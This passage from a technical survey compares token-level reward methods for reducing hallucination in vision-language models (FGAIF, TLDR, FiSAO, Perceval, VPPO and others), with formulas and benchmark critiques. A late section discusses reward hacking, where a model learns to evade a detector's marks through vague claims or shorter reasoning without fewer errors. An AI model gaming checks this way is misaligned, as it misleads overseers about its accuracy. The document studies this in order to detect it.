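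Gunjal and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning with these scores but did not run it. Instead, they had InstructBLIP write 64 descriptions of each image and kept the one with the best average sentence score. Human raters judged 87% of the factual content in these descriptions accurate, compared with 71% for ordinary descriptions. They also trained InstructBLIP directly on the labelled segments, making accurate ones more likely and inaccurate ones less likely, which raised accuracy to 83%. Both results come from only 50 images, and neither experiment compared the method with a reward model that scores whole responses.

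Using such a detector as a reward can have side effects. When the classifier had only two classes, accurate and inaccurate, it gave very high scores to analysis, such as remarks about mood, so training on it would have encouraged more of it. Penalising analysis left accuracy at 70%, and at a higher sampling temperature accuracy dropped to 58%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect this is because InstructBLIP often ends a description with a sentence of analysis. If training discourages that sentence, the description runs on, and the model starts inventing things once it has nothing accurate left to describe. Even the successful training made descriptions slightly more generic.

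### FGAIF: AI labels and a score for each clause

Jing and Du (2024), in *FGAIF*, replaced the annotators with AI models and did go on to use reinforcement learning. They first had LLaVA describe 3,500 images and split each description into sub-sentences (roughly, clauses). ChatGPT then broke each sub-sentence into minimal facts of three kinds. For "a red velvet couch with a cat lying on it", these include an object fact (there is a cat), an attribute fact (the couch is red) and a relation fact (the cat is lying on the couch).

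LLaVA 1.5 then compared each fact with the image. Although LLaVA 1.5 itself hallucinates, Jing and Du argue that such models make fewer errors in short judgements than in long descriptions. For each kind of fact, a sub-sentence gets the label 1 if any fact is wrong, 0 if all are right, and 2 if it contains no fact of that kind.

Three reward models, one for each kind of error, learn to predict these labels from the last token of the sub-sentence. They all have the architecture of LLaVA with 13 billion parameters, while the model in training has 7 billion. During PPO, they score new descriptions of 14,000 images, and the reward for token t is

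rₜ = −(w_o r_o + w_a r_a + w_r r_r) if token t ends a sub-sentence, otherwise 0

where r_o, r_a and r_r are the object, attribute and relation scores of that sub-sentence, and the w's are weights.

The penalty is therefore applied at the end of the clause, wherever the error is. Suppose the model writes "holding a racket near a bench", and only the racket is invented. The table shows the advantages from a penalty of 1, with γλ at 0.95 as before. The label "knows nothing" refers to a value function that always predicts zero, and "sees the error" refers to one that predicts the penalty as soon as the model has written "racket".

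| | "holding" | "racket" | "near" | "bench" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on "racket", value function knows nothing | −0.90 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty on "bench", value function knows nothing | −0.77 | −0.86 | −0.90 | −1 |
| Penalty on "bench", value function sees the error | −0.90 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, "bench", which is in the image, is penalised more than "racket", which is not. A good value function fixes this completely, but it has to recognise ungrounded words, which is what the reward models are meant to do. It also gets little training, because 14,000 images in batches of 256 make only 55 batches per pass. The errors partly average out over many captions, since grounded words also appear in clauses without a penalty.

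Scoring by clause also gives a clause with two invented objects the same label as a clause with one, so a model could reduce its penalty by putting several doubtful objects into one long clause. Since the formula contains only penalties, a description that makes no claims scores highest.

### How much FGAIF's clause scores added

In FGAIF's main comparison, with the original LLaVA-7B, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 22.0% to 6.2%, but the average length also fell, from 216 to 60. Jing and Du don't measure coverage, and they acknowledge that short answers do well on CHAIR and FaithScore.

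Their ablation gives a better idea of what the clause scores contributed. POPE, in the table, consists of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, and MMHal-Bench has 96 questions chosen to provoke hallucinations.

| | CHAIR per object | CHAIR per caption | POPE (F1) | MMHal-Bench answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 4.8% | 7.0% | 81.0 | 67% |
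| One reward model for the whole response | 4.7% | 7.0% | 81.4 | 60% |
| FGAIF, three models scoring clauses | 3.9% | 6.2% | 83.4 | 36% |

Without any reinforcement learning, the rate per caption is already 7.0%, far below LLaVA-7B's 22.0%. FGAIF must have started from a better model than the LLaVA-7B in the headline comparison, so most of the improvement did not come from reinforcement learning. The remaining gain on CHAIR is eight captions out of 1,000, which could be chance. The gain over the whole-response reward on MMHal-Bench is much larger, about 23 questions out of 96, so the fine-grained scores seem to help there.

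This doesn't show that the placement of the reward caused the improvement. The whole-response run used one reward model instead of FGAIF's three, so it also lacked separate scores for objects, attributes and relations. ESREAL's ablation has a similar limitation.

FGAIF apparently didn't reduce the general quality of answers. On LLaVA-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to 90 general questions, it scored 100.1, compared with 81.0 for LLaVA-7B and 94.1 for LLaVA-RLHF, which was trained on human preferences between whole responses. Jing and Du mention a reward model for fluency only as future work.

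### TLDR: a probability for every token

*TLDR* (Fu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) gets its labels by adding errors to captions and answers assumed to be correct. Llama-3.1-70B, a language model that cannot see the image, makes small changes, such as turning "a dog chasing a ball" into "a cat chasing a ball". The changes to captions cover eight kinds of error, including counts, positions, swapped colours and misread text. Another prompt checks that the new caption isn't just a paraphrase. Software then compares the two versions and labels the changed tokens bad and all the others good.

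This method is easy enough to use on more than 120,000 image-caption pairs, and its labels mark the exact position of each error. But, as in the test of ESREAL's detector, planted errors may be easier to catch than the mistakes vision-language models make on their own.

The detector is a vision-language model, either PaliGemma with 3 billion parameters or Llama 3.2 Vision with 11 billion. Fu and colleagues replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs, for each token of the response, a probability between 0 and 1 that it is good. A token with a probability below 0.5 counts as bad. For comparison, they also train a version of the same model that gives one score for the whole response.

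| | Tokens judged correctly | Responses judged correctly | Average precision on bad tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma, score per token | 98.6% | 83.1% | 41.3 |
| PaliGemma, one score | – | 81.1% | – |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, score per token | 98.9% | 88.2% | 45.7 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, one score | – | 86.7% | – |
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 95.5% | 52.9% | 19.7 |

More than 95% of the tokens are good, so a detector that never found an error would also score above 95%, which makes the 98.6% accuracy less impressive than it sounds. The last column is more informative. It shows the share of flagged tokens that are really bad, averaged over all possible thresholds, and this average is below one half. Labelling every token also made the verdict on the whole response 1.5 to 2 points more accurate, probably because the model learns more when the labels show where the error is.

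Fu and colleagues designed TLDR for reinforcement learning but report no reinforcement learning runs. Instead, they used it to help a model correct itself. TLDR flagged 25 of 800 captions by GPT-4V, and GPT-4V rewrote 21 of those captions when the bad tokens were pointed out. Human judges found 12 better, 7 no different and 2 worse. Without the token marks, GPT-4V rewrote 15, of which only 2 were better. TLDR also cut the average time people took to correct captions from 111 to 33 seconds.

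Fu and colleagues' other experiment is closer to training the underlying vision-language model. Training the detector changes that model's weights, so they put the original output layer back and tested the result as an ordinary model. With a quarter of the weight change applied, accuracy on a counting test rose from 69.2% to 71.7% for PaliGemma and from 55.0% to 67.5% for Llama. With the full change, PaliGemma's accuracy fell to 12.5%.

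The share of PaliGemma's captions with a bad token also fell, from 17.5% to 4.0%, while Llama's barely changed, from 1.9% to 1.7%. But these bad tokens were identified by TLDR, and a model that has been through the detector's training may well produce text that the detector scores highly, whether or not the text is accurate. Fu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the training making good tokens more likely and bad ones less likely. However, the training teaches the model to recognise good tokens, so any effect on what it writes is indirect.

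### FiSAO: scoring object words with CLIP

FiSAO, the method in *Fine-Grained Verifiers* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), uses CLIP instead of training a detector. LLaVA already uses CLIP's image encoder. CLIP turns both words and images into vectors, so the dot product of the vectors for "racket" and the photograph measures how well they match. Cui and colleagues present this as the first use of token-level rewards in vision-language models, but ESREAL used them earlier.

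FiSAO scores only words on a list of objects. The list began with 1,204 labels from two image datasets and grew to 5,678 words with plurals and synonyms from a dictionary database. Some of the synonyms belong to other meanings of the label. For example, "chair" added "lead" and "moderate", "cat" added "purge", and "jar" added "shock". If a caption mentions stairs that lead to a door, FiSAO may treat "lead" as an object and look for it in the picture.

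To decide what counts as a good match, Cui and colleagues calculate the average score of correct objects, μ_gt, and of invented ones, μ_hal, in the model's own captions of annotated images. They then leave a margin λ on either side:

- A word that scores below μ_hal − λ gets a negative reward.
- A word that scores above μ_gt + λ gets a positive reward.
- Every other word gets zero.

The scores run from roughly 20 to 100, and λ is 10. The software scales the rewards to lie between −1 and 1 and subtracts a KL penalty from those that are not zero. Since the rule rewards correct objects, it encourages the model to keep naming them, unlike FGAIF's penalties. However, it rewards every mention, so it doesn't discourage the model from naming the same object repeatedly.

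The training objective is a variant of PPO's:

L = E[ Σ min(ρₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)) · Rₜ ]

Here the reward Rₜ replaces the advantage, so a penalty on "racket" does not affect "holding". The formula also takes the minimum before multiplying by the reward, which makes no difference when the reward is positive. When the reward is negative, ordinary PPO stops lowering a word's probability once it has fallen to 1 − ε times its old value, but this version keeps lowering it. If the code follows the formula, only the KL penalty limits this drop for a correct word that CLIP happens to score badly.

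Cui and colleagues trained LLaVA 1.5 (7 billion parameters) and InstructBLIP (13 billion) on 8,000 examples. The caption score in the table averages BLEU, ROUGE and CIDEr. SEED-Bench and GQA test general visual understanding.

| | LLaVA 1.5 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|
| CHAIR per caption | 54.3% → 39.9% | 60.3% → 42.2% |
| CHAIR per object | 11.3% → 9.9% | 11.9% → 8.8% |
| POPE | 85.9 → 85.7 | 84.8 → 83.7 |
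| Caption score | 56.6 → 61.2 | 65.5 → 66.7 |
| SEED-Bench | 58.6 → 60.6 | 38.5 → 40.0 |
| GQA | 62.0 → 62.0 | 48.0 → 48.2 |

The models kept their general ability. For LLaVA, the hallucination rate per caption fell by 27% but the rate per object by only 12%, as we would expect if the captions also became shorter. The overlap scores also suggest shorter captions. BLEU and CIDEr rose, but METEOR, which gives more weight to how much of the reference caption the model recovers, fell from 0.293 to 0.281. The results don't include a coverage score, which would settle the question.

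Cui and colleagues argue against whole-sentence rewards by showing that CLIP tends to give single words lower scores when they name invented objects, but scores sentences about the same whether or not an object is real. This is unsurprising, since a sentence with one invented object usually contains several real ones. They also ran PPO without the token rewards, which left the rate per caption at 55.3%, but they do not say what that run rewarded. They compared FiSAO with methods that learn from preferences between whole responses. One of these, POVID, had a lower rate than FiSAO on LLaVA, at 35.2%, but FiSAO did best on InstructBLIP.

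### How well detectors find the wrong word now

Park and colleagues' results on the HalLoc dataset are more informative about detection than TLDR's overall accuracy, because they include both precision (the share of flagged words that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong words that are flagged). The table shows their best detector for each type of text.

| Text | Average length | Words that are wrong | Precision | Recall |
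|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions | 1 word | 91% | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Responses to instructions | 7 words | 28% | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Captions | 58 words | 5% | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The figures for short answers are almost uninformative, because a detector that flagged every word would do equally well. The detector is useful on the one-sentence responses. On captions, it misses more than a quarter of the errors, and more than a quarter of its flags are wrong. It is still far better than the simple alternative of flagging words that the vision-language model itself considered improbable. That method had a precision of 0.12 and a recall of 0.30 on captions. CHAIR's word list did even worse as a detector, finding 8% of the planted object errors.

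*HalluScope*, which Jin, Huang and colleagues published in 2026, uses a much stronger detector. They trained Qwen3-VL to copy out a response with tags around the wrong passages, name the type of each error and explain it. Gemini-3-Pro labelled about 28,000 responses for this, marking existing errors in just over half and inserting new ones in the rest. The detector itself was trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, which rewarded it for tagging the right passages.

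On HalLoc's captions, the 8-billion-parameter version of HalluScope found 89% of the errors, compared with 76% for GPT-5.5 and 69% for Gemini-3-Pro. This test doesn't count false alarms, though, so a detector can do well by flagging a lot. F1, a stricter measure, combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100 and gives partial credit for overlapping passages. By this measure, HalluScope scored 79 on mathematical problems with pictures but only 47 on the human-labelled descriptions from M-HalDetect, about the same as Gemini-3-Pro's 48. Finding errors in ordinary descriptions of photographs, which the earlier token-level rewards were meant to do, is still hard.

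Jin and colleagues sent the detector's explanations back to the model that wrote the response and asked for a new version, four times. They did not use the detector as a reward either. LLaVA 1.5's rate of invented objects fell from 7.5% to 4.2% with no loss of coverage. The newer Qwen3-VL's rate barely changed, from 7.5% to 7.4%, but its accuracy on a broader set of questions rose from 69% to 81%.

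### What false alarms do to training

HalLoc's average caption has 57.5 words, of which 2.7 are wrong. At a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.71, the detector flags 1.9 of the wrong words and about 0.75 correct ones, or 1.4% of the correct words. As training succeeds, wrong words become rarer while correct ones remain common. Once captions average one wrong word each, the same detector flags 0.71 wrong words and 0.77 correct ones per caption, so more than half of the penalties fall on correct words.

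False alarms do less harm when they are random. If every correct word has the same 1.4% risk of being wrongly penalised, even a small reward for naming real objects outweighs the occasional penalty, and the mistakes mostly slow training down. But detectors tend to fail on particular things, such as small objects, unusual words and positions. If the detector wrongly flags half of all correct mentions of forks, the model can learn not to mention them.

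None of the experiments described here varied only the false-alarm rate. FiSAO's margin comes closest, since a narrower margin lets more doubtful words receive a reward or penalty.

| LLaVA 1.5 with FiSAO | CHAIR per caption | CHAIR per object | Caption score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.3% | 11.3% | 56.6 |
| λ = 5 | 53.3% | 10.8% | 57.1 |
| λ = 10 | 39.9% | 9.9% | 61.2 |
| λ = 20 | 56.5% | 13.6% | 59.7 |

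With a margin of 5, almost all of the benefit disappears, as we would expect if wrong penalties cancel out the right ones. A margin of 20 should produce the fewest wrong penalties, but it left the model worse than before training, perhaps because too few words received any reward. Four of the general benchmark scores for λ = 5 match those of the run without token rewards to the last digit, so one of the two rows may contain a copying error. Because the result depends so heavily on one setting, it needs to be repeated on other models before anyone relies on it.

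### Labels, extra models and tokenisers

Better labels would reduce the false alarms, but all the sources of labels contain errors. Human checkers found that 91% of the words marked as wrong in HalLoc were wrong. For HalluScope, three annotators reviewed 100 test responses and accepted the labels in 86% of them by majority vote, though much of the disagreement was about the type of error. FiSAO doesn't need labels for individual responses, but it still needs annotated images to set its two averages.

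The detector also has to run on every response during training. HalLoc's needs the least compute. It is a small encoder that trained in ten hours on four GPUs and processes the whole response in one pass. TLDR also needs one pass, but through a model of 3 or 11 billion parameters. HalluScope took about 14 hours to train and must generate the entire response again with tags, which is much slower than processing it in one pass. The checking model in Perceval, a later method, also generates text. FiSAO's scorer is small, but LLaVA contains only CLIP's image encoder, so the text encoder must also be loaded into memory.

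Finally, the detector's scores must be assigned to the right tokens. Vision-language models use different tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. TLDR's detector might treat "racket" as one token while the model in training splits it into "rack" and "et". A developer can match the scores to tokens by their position in the text, but must then decide where to put the penalty. Penalising both pieces doubles the penalty for the word merely because the tokeniser splits it. Penalising only "et" targets a piece that was nearly inevitable after "rack". The first piece is usually the better place for the penalty, since it largely determines the rest of the word.

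FGAIF largely avoids this problem because its reward models and the model being trained both belong to the LLaVA family. In FiSAO, the problem can go unnoticed. Its rule checks whether a token is on the list of object words, so an object whose name is split into two tokens never gets a score unless the software first joins them.

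## Perceval: lowering the credit of wrong phrases in a reasoning trace

Min and colleagues trained a vision-language model using Perceval, which they presented at the CVPR conference in 2026. Perceval checks the reasoning that the model writes before its final answer and marks the wrong phrases. GRPO then gives those phrases less credit than the rest of the response. Fu and colleagues and Jin and colleagues also built detectors that mark wrong words, but neither group trained a vision-language model against its detector.

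Unlike a caption, a reasoning trace leads to an answer that software can check, so the model already gets a reward for answering correctly. The detector only has to adjust how much of that reward each word receives.

### How Perceval marks a phrase

Min and colleagues took most of their questions from visual search datasets, in which the model must find a small object in a large image, and added some on mathematics and general image understanding. Qwen2.5-VL answered each question three times. Gemini-2.5-Pro, a much stronger model from Google, compared the responses with the images and listed the errors. Fine-tuning on these lists produced two versions of Perceval, with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

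Qwen2.5-VL made these errors on its own, whereas TLDR and HalLoc were trained on errors that a language model had deliberately inserted. Perceval's training data should therefore resemble the traces it later evaluates. But Min and colleagues report no precision or recall for the detector, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

Perceval and Gemini use the same prompt, with instructions to list the claims in the response, check each one against the image, and then either list the wrong phrases verbatim or state that the response is correct.

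In one example from Min and colleagues, a response describes a man on a bicycle with a promotional surfboard behind him. The object is a tyre, and Perceval marks the whole 17-word sentence about the surfboard. It also marks "The man is riding a bicycle", although only "riding" is in dispute, since its output also describes him as sitting on the bicycle. The evidence it gives that he is stationary is the lack of motion blur and the position of his feet on the pedals, but a rider's feet would be there too.

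Software then searches the response for exact matches of each listed phrase and builds a mask m, which is 1 for every token inside a match and 0 elsewhere. If Perceval paraphrases an error instead of copying it, the search finds nothing and the wrong phrase keeps its full credit. The prompt also includes an instruction to report critical details that the response left out, but an omission has no phrase to mark, so the penalty can't discourage it.

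### A false phrase in a correct response still gains

The new advantage of each token is

A′ = A − α · m · |A|

where A is the advantage that GRPO gave the whole response and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty. Min and colleagues use α = 0.1 in their main experiments. Here is what that does to some phrases from the four responses about the woman's white cap:

| Phrase | In the image? | Final answer | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage with the penalty |
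|---|---|---|---|---|
| "holding a racket" | no | right | +1 | +0.9 |
| "a white cap" | yes | right | +1 | +1 |
| "a grey cap" | no | wrong | −1 | −1.1 |
| "in front of a bench" | yes | wrong | −1 | −1 |

The final answer still decides the direction of every update, so the racket gains and the bench loses. The detector changes only the size.

The penalty therefore has to work through repetition, and its strength depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a share p of the responses in a group is correct, and the false phrase is equally common in correct and wrong ones. Correct responses have an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and wrong ones −√(p/(1 − p)). Weighted by how common they are, these cancel, and what remains is the penalty:

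average advantage of the false phrase = −2α√(p(1 − p))

With α = 0.1, this is −0.1 when half of the answers are right and −0.066 when seven out of eight are. So the pressure against a false phrase weakens as the model gets better at the question, even if the phrase stays just as common.

The penalty may be too small to stop training from reinforcing a false phrase that occurs mainly in correct responses. When half the answers in a group are right, training makes the phrase more likely on balance if more than 55% of its occurrences are in correct responses. Correct responses contain such phrases often enough for this to matter. For *Do You See Me* (2025), annotators read the reasoning of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, and found perception errors in 29.0% of the responses with correct answers.

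FSPO, a text-only method from *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025), reverses the sign of the advantage instead. It splits the reasoning into sentences and checks each one against passages from a source such as Wikipedia. A false sentence in a response with an advantage of +1 gets −1, which corresponds to α = 2 in Perceval's formula. A true sentence in a response with an advantage of −1 gets +1. In the cap example, this would discourage the mention of the racket and encourage the mention of the bench.

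FSPO's stronger penalty makes the detector's mistakes more harmful. If its checker wrongly rejects a true sentence in a successful response, training discourages that sentence at full strength, whereas the same mistake by Perceval at α = 0.1 removes only a tenth of the sentence's credit, so training still reinforces it. A weak penalty is sensible when the detector's precision is unknown, but it does little to discourage errors in responses that reach the right answer.

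### When every response gets the same reward

Suppose all four responses had answered "white" and mentioned the racket. Every reward is 1, so the standard deviation is zero and GRPO's formula divides zero by zero. According to *SCOPE-RL* (2026), standard implementations set the advantage to zero in this case, so the group contributes no reward signal. Perceval's penalty is a multiple of that advantage, so it is also zero, and the detector has no effect on training even if it marks the racket in all four responses. The same happens when all the answers are wrong.

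Uniform groups become more common as training succeeds. If the model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, all eight responses in a group will be correct in 43% of cases. At 60% accuracy, this happens in under 2% of cases. Min and colleagues don't report how many of their groups were uniform.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. They trained a small text-only model to explain decisions about access to computer systems, and in one run they rewarded it only for stating the right decision. The model soon did so in every response, and 137 of the 150 training steps gave no signal. The quality of its explanations, which an exact check measured separately on a scale from 0 to 1, barely changed, from 0.73 to 0.71. Perceval's rule would have changed nothing in those 137 steps, however good the detector.

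*EP-GRPO* (2026) describes how DAPO, the GRPO variant, detects uniform groups and samples again. This avoids wasted updates, but it doesn't correct the false phrase about the racket. If the model always gets the colour of the cap right, resampling only produces more uniform groups.

One remedy is to make the reward depend on the reasoning. FSPO adds the average sentence score to the answer reward, so two correct responses with different numbers of false sentences no longer tie. However, four responses with equally long reasoning and the same number of false sentences could still tie.

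Another option is a penalty that does not depend on the group. ESREAL uses such penalties, as does *BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which trains text-only models to answer questions from supplied documents. BALTO gives every wrong token an advantage of −1. The tokens of supported claims in the same response share an equal positive total, and all other tokens get zero. The racket would then count against the model in all four responses.

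Li and colleagues compared BALTO with FSPO and GRPO on financial questions. The GRPO run rewarded responses that contained no false claims. An answer counts as informative if it keeps enough of the content in the untrained model's answer.

| Qwen3-8B, financial questions | Answers without a false claim | Informative answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one reward per response | 90.2% | 39.1% |
| FSPO | 59.4% | 82.0% |
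| BALTO | 92.5% | 57.9% |

Plain GRPO removed most of the errors, but also much of the content. FSPO, which like Perceval ties its changes to the group's advantage, kept the content but left many more errors. BALTO did best on errors and second best on content. These results are for text and come from the developers of one of the three methods, but they suggest that a fixed penalty can be worth its extra risk.

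### Small gains over plain GRPO

Min and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, each with a Perceval of the same size. They applied the penalty only to questions about perception and used ordinary GRPO for other questions, such as those on mathematics. The table compares accuracy after training with ordinary GRPO and after training with GRPO plus Perceval.

| Benchmark | What it contains | 3 billion | 7 billion |
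|---|---|---|---|
| V* | small objects in large images | 80.10 → 83.25 | 84.29 → 86.39 |
| BLINK | basic visual skills, such as judging depth | 49.13 → 48.75 | 53.55 → 54.49 |
| MMStar | questions that require the image | 55.3 → 55.8 | 62.0 → 63.8 |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite | practical tasks, such as reading signs | 46.8 → 47.6 | 49.5 → 50.0 |
| RealWorldQA | photographs from vehicles and other settings | 62.1 → 64.9 | 66.4 → 67.4 |
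| MathVision | competition mathematics with figures | 23.36 → 26.32 | 27.96 → 30.92 |
| MathVista | mixed mathematics with images | 65.1 → 65.6 | 71.7 → 72.0 |
| ChartQA | charts | 83.32 → 86.48 | 85.16 → 84.44 |

Most of the improvement on V* came from GRPO itself. Before any reinforcement learning, the models scored 60.73 and 62.30. V* has only 191 images, so Perceval added six correct answers for the smaller model and four for the larger one, and either gain could be due to chance.

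The consistency across benchmarks is better evidence, since accuracy rose in 14 of the 16 comparisons, with small losses on BLINK for the smaller model and on ChartQA for the larger one. But the eight scores in each column come from the same pair of trained models, so one lucky training run could raise several of them together. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show how much of the gain is due to chance.

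It is less clear which skill improved. Min and colleagues present the smaller model's rise from 86.95 to 90.43 as a gain in judging positions, but their table lists it under attributes, such as colour. The larger model's gain did come mainly from judging positions, where its score rose from 82.89 to 86.84. Both models also gained about three points on MathVision, although Perceval did not intervene on mathematical questions during training. Min and colleagues attribute this to better perception, which is plausible because a model that misreads a figure will often get the problem wrong.

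All of these scores measure the final answer. As *Journey Before Destination* (2025) points out, a correct answer can follow from reasoning that the image doesn't support, so higher accuracy does not show that the reasoning contains fewer false phrases. Min and colleagues don't measure fluency or invented objects in captions, and they don't compare the length of the traces. Their one worked comparison is encouraging, but they chose it to illustrate success. Both models are asked whether a blue truck is to the left or right of a white vehicle. The GRPO model simply answers "left", while the Perceval model first locates the white vehicle near a building with a red roof and then correctly answers "right".

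Perceval can also help after training. It cuts a response off just before the first marked phrase and lets the model continue from there, repeating this if necessary. With up to four rounds, the smaller model reached 87.96% on V*, compared with 85.34% for a majority vote among four responses.

### Why a stronger penalty did worse

Min and colleagues trained the smaller model with four values of α, where 0 is plain GRPO.

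| Benchmark | α = 0 | α = 0.03 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* | 80.10 | 81.68 | 83.25 | 78.53 |
| RealWorldQA | 62.17 | 63.09 | 64.92 | 61.78 |
| MathVision | 23.36 | 22.70 | 26.32 | 22.04 |
| ChartQA | 83.32 | 84.44 | 85.04 | 84.56 |

Min and colleagues used α = 0.1 in the main results because it scored best in the sweep, but they ran the sweep on benchmarks that also appear in those results. This probably inflates the smaller model's scores a little. The larger model's gains are better evidence because the sweep did not include that model. The ChartQA score at α = 0.1 is also 85.04 in the sweep but 86.48 in the main table, for what should be the same setting. That gap is larger than several of the reported gains.

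With α at 0.3, the model did worse than with no penalty on three of the four benchmarks, though on V* the difference is only three questions. Min and colleagues attribute this to the penalty on harmless words inside the marked phrases. When "The man is riding a bicycle" is marked because of one disputed word, the other five words are penalised too, and a larger α increases their penalty.

Li and colleagues' experiments support this explanation. BALTO normally penalises only the words that make a claim false, such as the figure in a sentence about a fall in revenue. Penalising the whole claim instead lowered BALTO's score, the product of its measures for error-free and informative answers, from 53.6 to 38.6. Marking 20% of the correct tokens as wrong lowered the score to 33.2, while missing 20% of the wrong ones lowered it only to 48.7. Penalising correct words seems to do more damage than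 missing errors. But BALTO's penalty is −1, and Perceval's much smaller penalties could do little damage when they fall on correct words.

Another possible explanation is that Perceval upsets the balance between positive and negative advantages. GRPO's advantages add up to zero across the responses in a group, but Perceval only subtracts from them, and it subtracts three times as much at α = 0.3 as at 0.1. When Li and colleagues removed the positive advantages that balance BALTO's penalties, the share of error-free answers fell from 92.5% to 78.2%, and the share of informative ones from 57.9% to 36.1%. FSPO's results also fit this explanation. It reverses the advantage of whole sentences, including their harmless words, and still did better than plain GRPO in its developers' tests, perhaps because it also raises the advantage of true sentences in failed responses.

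Min and colleagues' sweep can't distinguish between the two. A run at α = 0.3 that kept the same marks but raised the credit of the unmarked words to compensate would help separate them. If accuracy recovered, the imbalance was the problem.

### Does a level flag rate rule out reward hacking?

The model could hack the reward by learning to avoid Perceval's marks without making fewer errors. Min and colleagues argue that this did not happen, because the share of responses with at least one mark fell at first during training and then levelled off. They argue that the share would have kept falling if the model had been learning to evade the detector.

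This doesn't follow, because a share that keeps falling could also mean that the model is making fewer errors, which is the purpose of the training. A level share is compatible with hacking, because a model can find a trick early and keep using it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes text-only experiments in which a model exploited a faulty checker until nearly every response passed, after which its true accuracy stopped improving. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that a reward curve alone can mislead.

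Those models had almost reached the checker's top score, whereas Perceval was still marking some responses, so the cases are not quite alike. The plateau may simply occur because the penalty disappears from groups as they become uniformly correct, so their remaining false phrases stay. False alarms would also keep the share above zero. If Perceval wrongly marks one clean response in ten, the share can't fall much below 10% unless the model learns to avoid the false alarms too.

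The way the penalty works gives Min and colleagues a better argument. A reward model that scores the whole response can make a bad response look better than a good one. Perceval at α = 0.1 can only change a phrase's advantage by a tenth. This weakness leaves the racket phrase with an advantage of +0.9, but it also means the model gains little by getting a wrong phrase past Perceval.

But the model still has some incentive to avoid marks, and some ways of doing so are easy to find. The prompt tells Perceval not to flag "reasonable interpretations", so it may leave a vague or hedged claim unmarked when it would mark a definite one. A shorter trace also contains fewer phrases to mark. Either change would lower the share of marked responses, even if the model had not become better at reading the image.

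To test this directly, people could check responses that Perceval left unmarked at the beginning and end of training. If the later ones contained more missed errors, the model would have learned to evade Perceval. Running Perceval on the plain GRPO model's responses would also show how much of the early fall was due to the penalty, since a model that learns to answer correctly may make fewer perception errors anyway.

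## VPPO: updating only the words that depend on the image

*Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (Huang et al., released in October 2025 and presented at ICLR 2026) introduces VPPO (Visually-Perceptive Policy Optimization). VPPO uses the model's own probabilities to find the words that depend on the image, then trains only on those words. It needs no detector or labels, whereas Perceval requires a second vision-language model to read every response during training.

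VPPO concentrates training on the words for which the model needs the image, which is meant to make it better at reading images. It doesn't check whether a word is true, so it doesn't penalise words for being ungrounded.

### Scoring one response with two images

The model first writes its response with the true image. Software then makes a damaged copy of the image by dividing it into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and blacking out each square with probability one half. The model processes the same response again with the damaged copy, without generating new text. The visual dependence of each token is the KL divergence, as defined earlier, between the model's two predictions for that token.

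Suppose the vocabulary has only two words, "white" and "grey", and the response so far is "Her cap is". With the true image, the model gives "white" a probability of 0.9 and "grey" 0.1. With the damaged image, it gives each 0.5. The dependence is

KL = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368

If "white" still had a probability of 0.8 with the damaged image, the dependence would be only 0.037. Huang and colleagues found that dependence averaged 0.09 per token in responses to mathematical problems.

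The exact formula gives a score of 0.368 whichever word the model then writes. But comparing full distributions over a real vocabulary takes a lot of memory, so Huang and colleagues estimate the score with a function called low_var_kl. In its usual form, this function computes the one-word estimate r − 1 − ln r described earlier.

| Word written | Probability with true image | Probability with damaged image | r | Estimated dependence |
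|---|---|---|---|---|
| "white" | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| "grey" | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 2.39 |

The model writes "white" nine times out of ten, so the estimates average 0.368, which is the correct value. But "grey", which the image made less likely, scores about 17 times as high as "white". So a word that the model writes despite the evidence in the image counts as strongly dependent on the image.

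This may explain why a simpler score did worse. Huang and colleagues tried scoring each written word by its probability with the true image minus its probability with the damaged one. Average accuracy fell from 57.5% to 50.3%, below the 55.0% of ordinary training. They attribute this to the simpler score ignoring all the words the model didn't write, but the usual low_var_kl ignores them too. A more important difference could be that the simpler score is −0.4 for "grey", which puts it near the bottom of the ranking instead of the top. Much of VPPO's benefit may come from training on words that the image made less likely.

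The score also depends partly on how easily the damage to the image hides the evidence for a word. If the label of an angle fits inside one square, it stays visible half the time, and the word that depends on it then scores close to zero. A person who fills half the photograph is still recognisable when every second square is black. Huang and colleagues also tried heavy random noise (56.5%), blurring (56.4%) and a plain grey image (56.4%). All three beat ordinary training, so VPPO doesn't depend on one particular kind of damage.

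The second pass takes little compute because the model processes all the tokens at once. It lengthened training from 15.5 to 17.0 hours on eight GPUs.

### Token Preference Optimization: an earlier use of damaged images

In *Token Preference Optimization with Self-Calibrated Visual-Anchored Rewards for Hallucination Mitigation*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) had already used damaged images to weight tokens. Their method, TPO, extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on ready-made pairs of responses to make the better response in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

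TPO adds noise to the image and computes a score s for each token. This is the token's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) with the clean image minus its logit with the noisy one. The token's weight is

c = 0.5 + σ(s) in the better response, and c = 1.5 − σ(s) in the worse one

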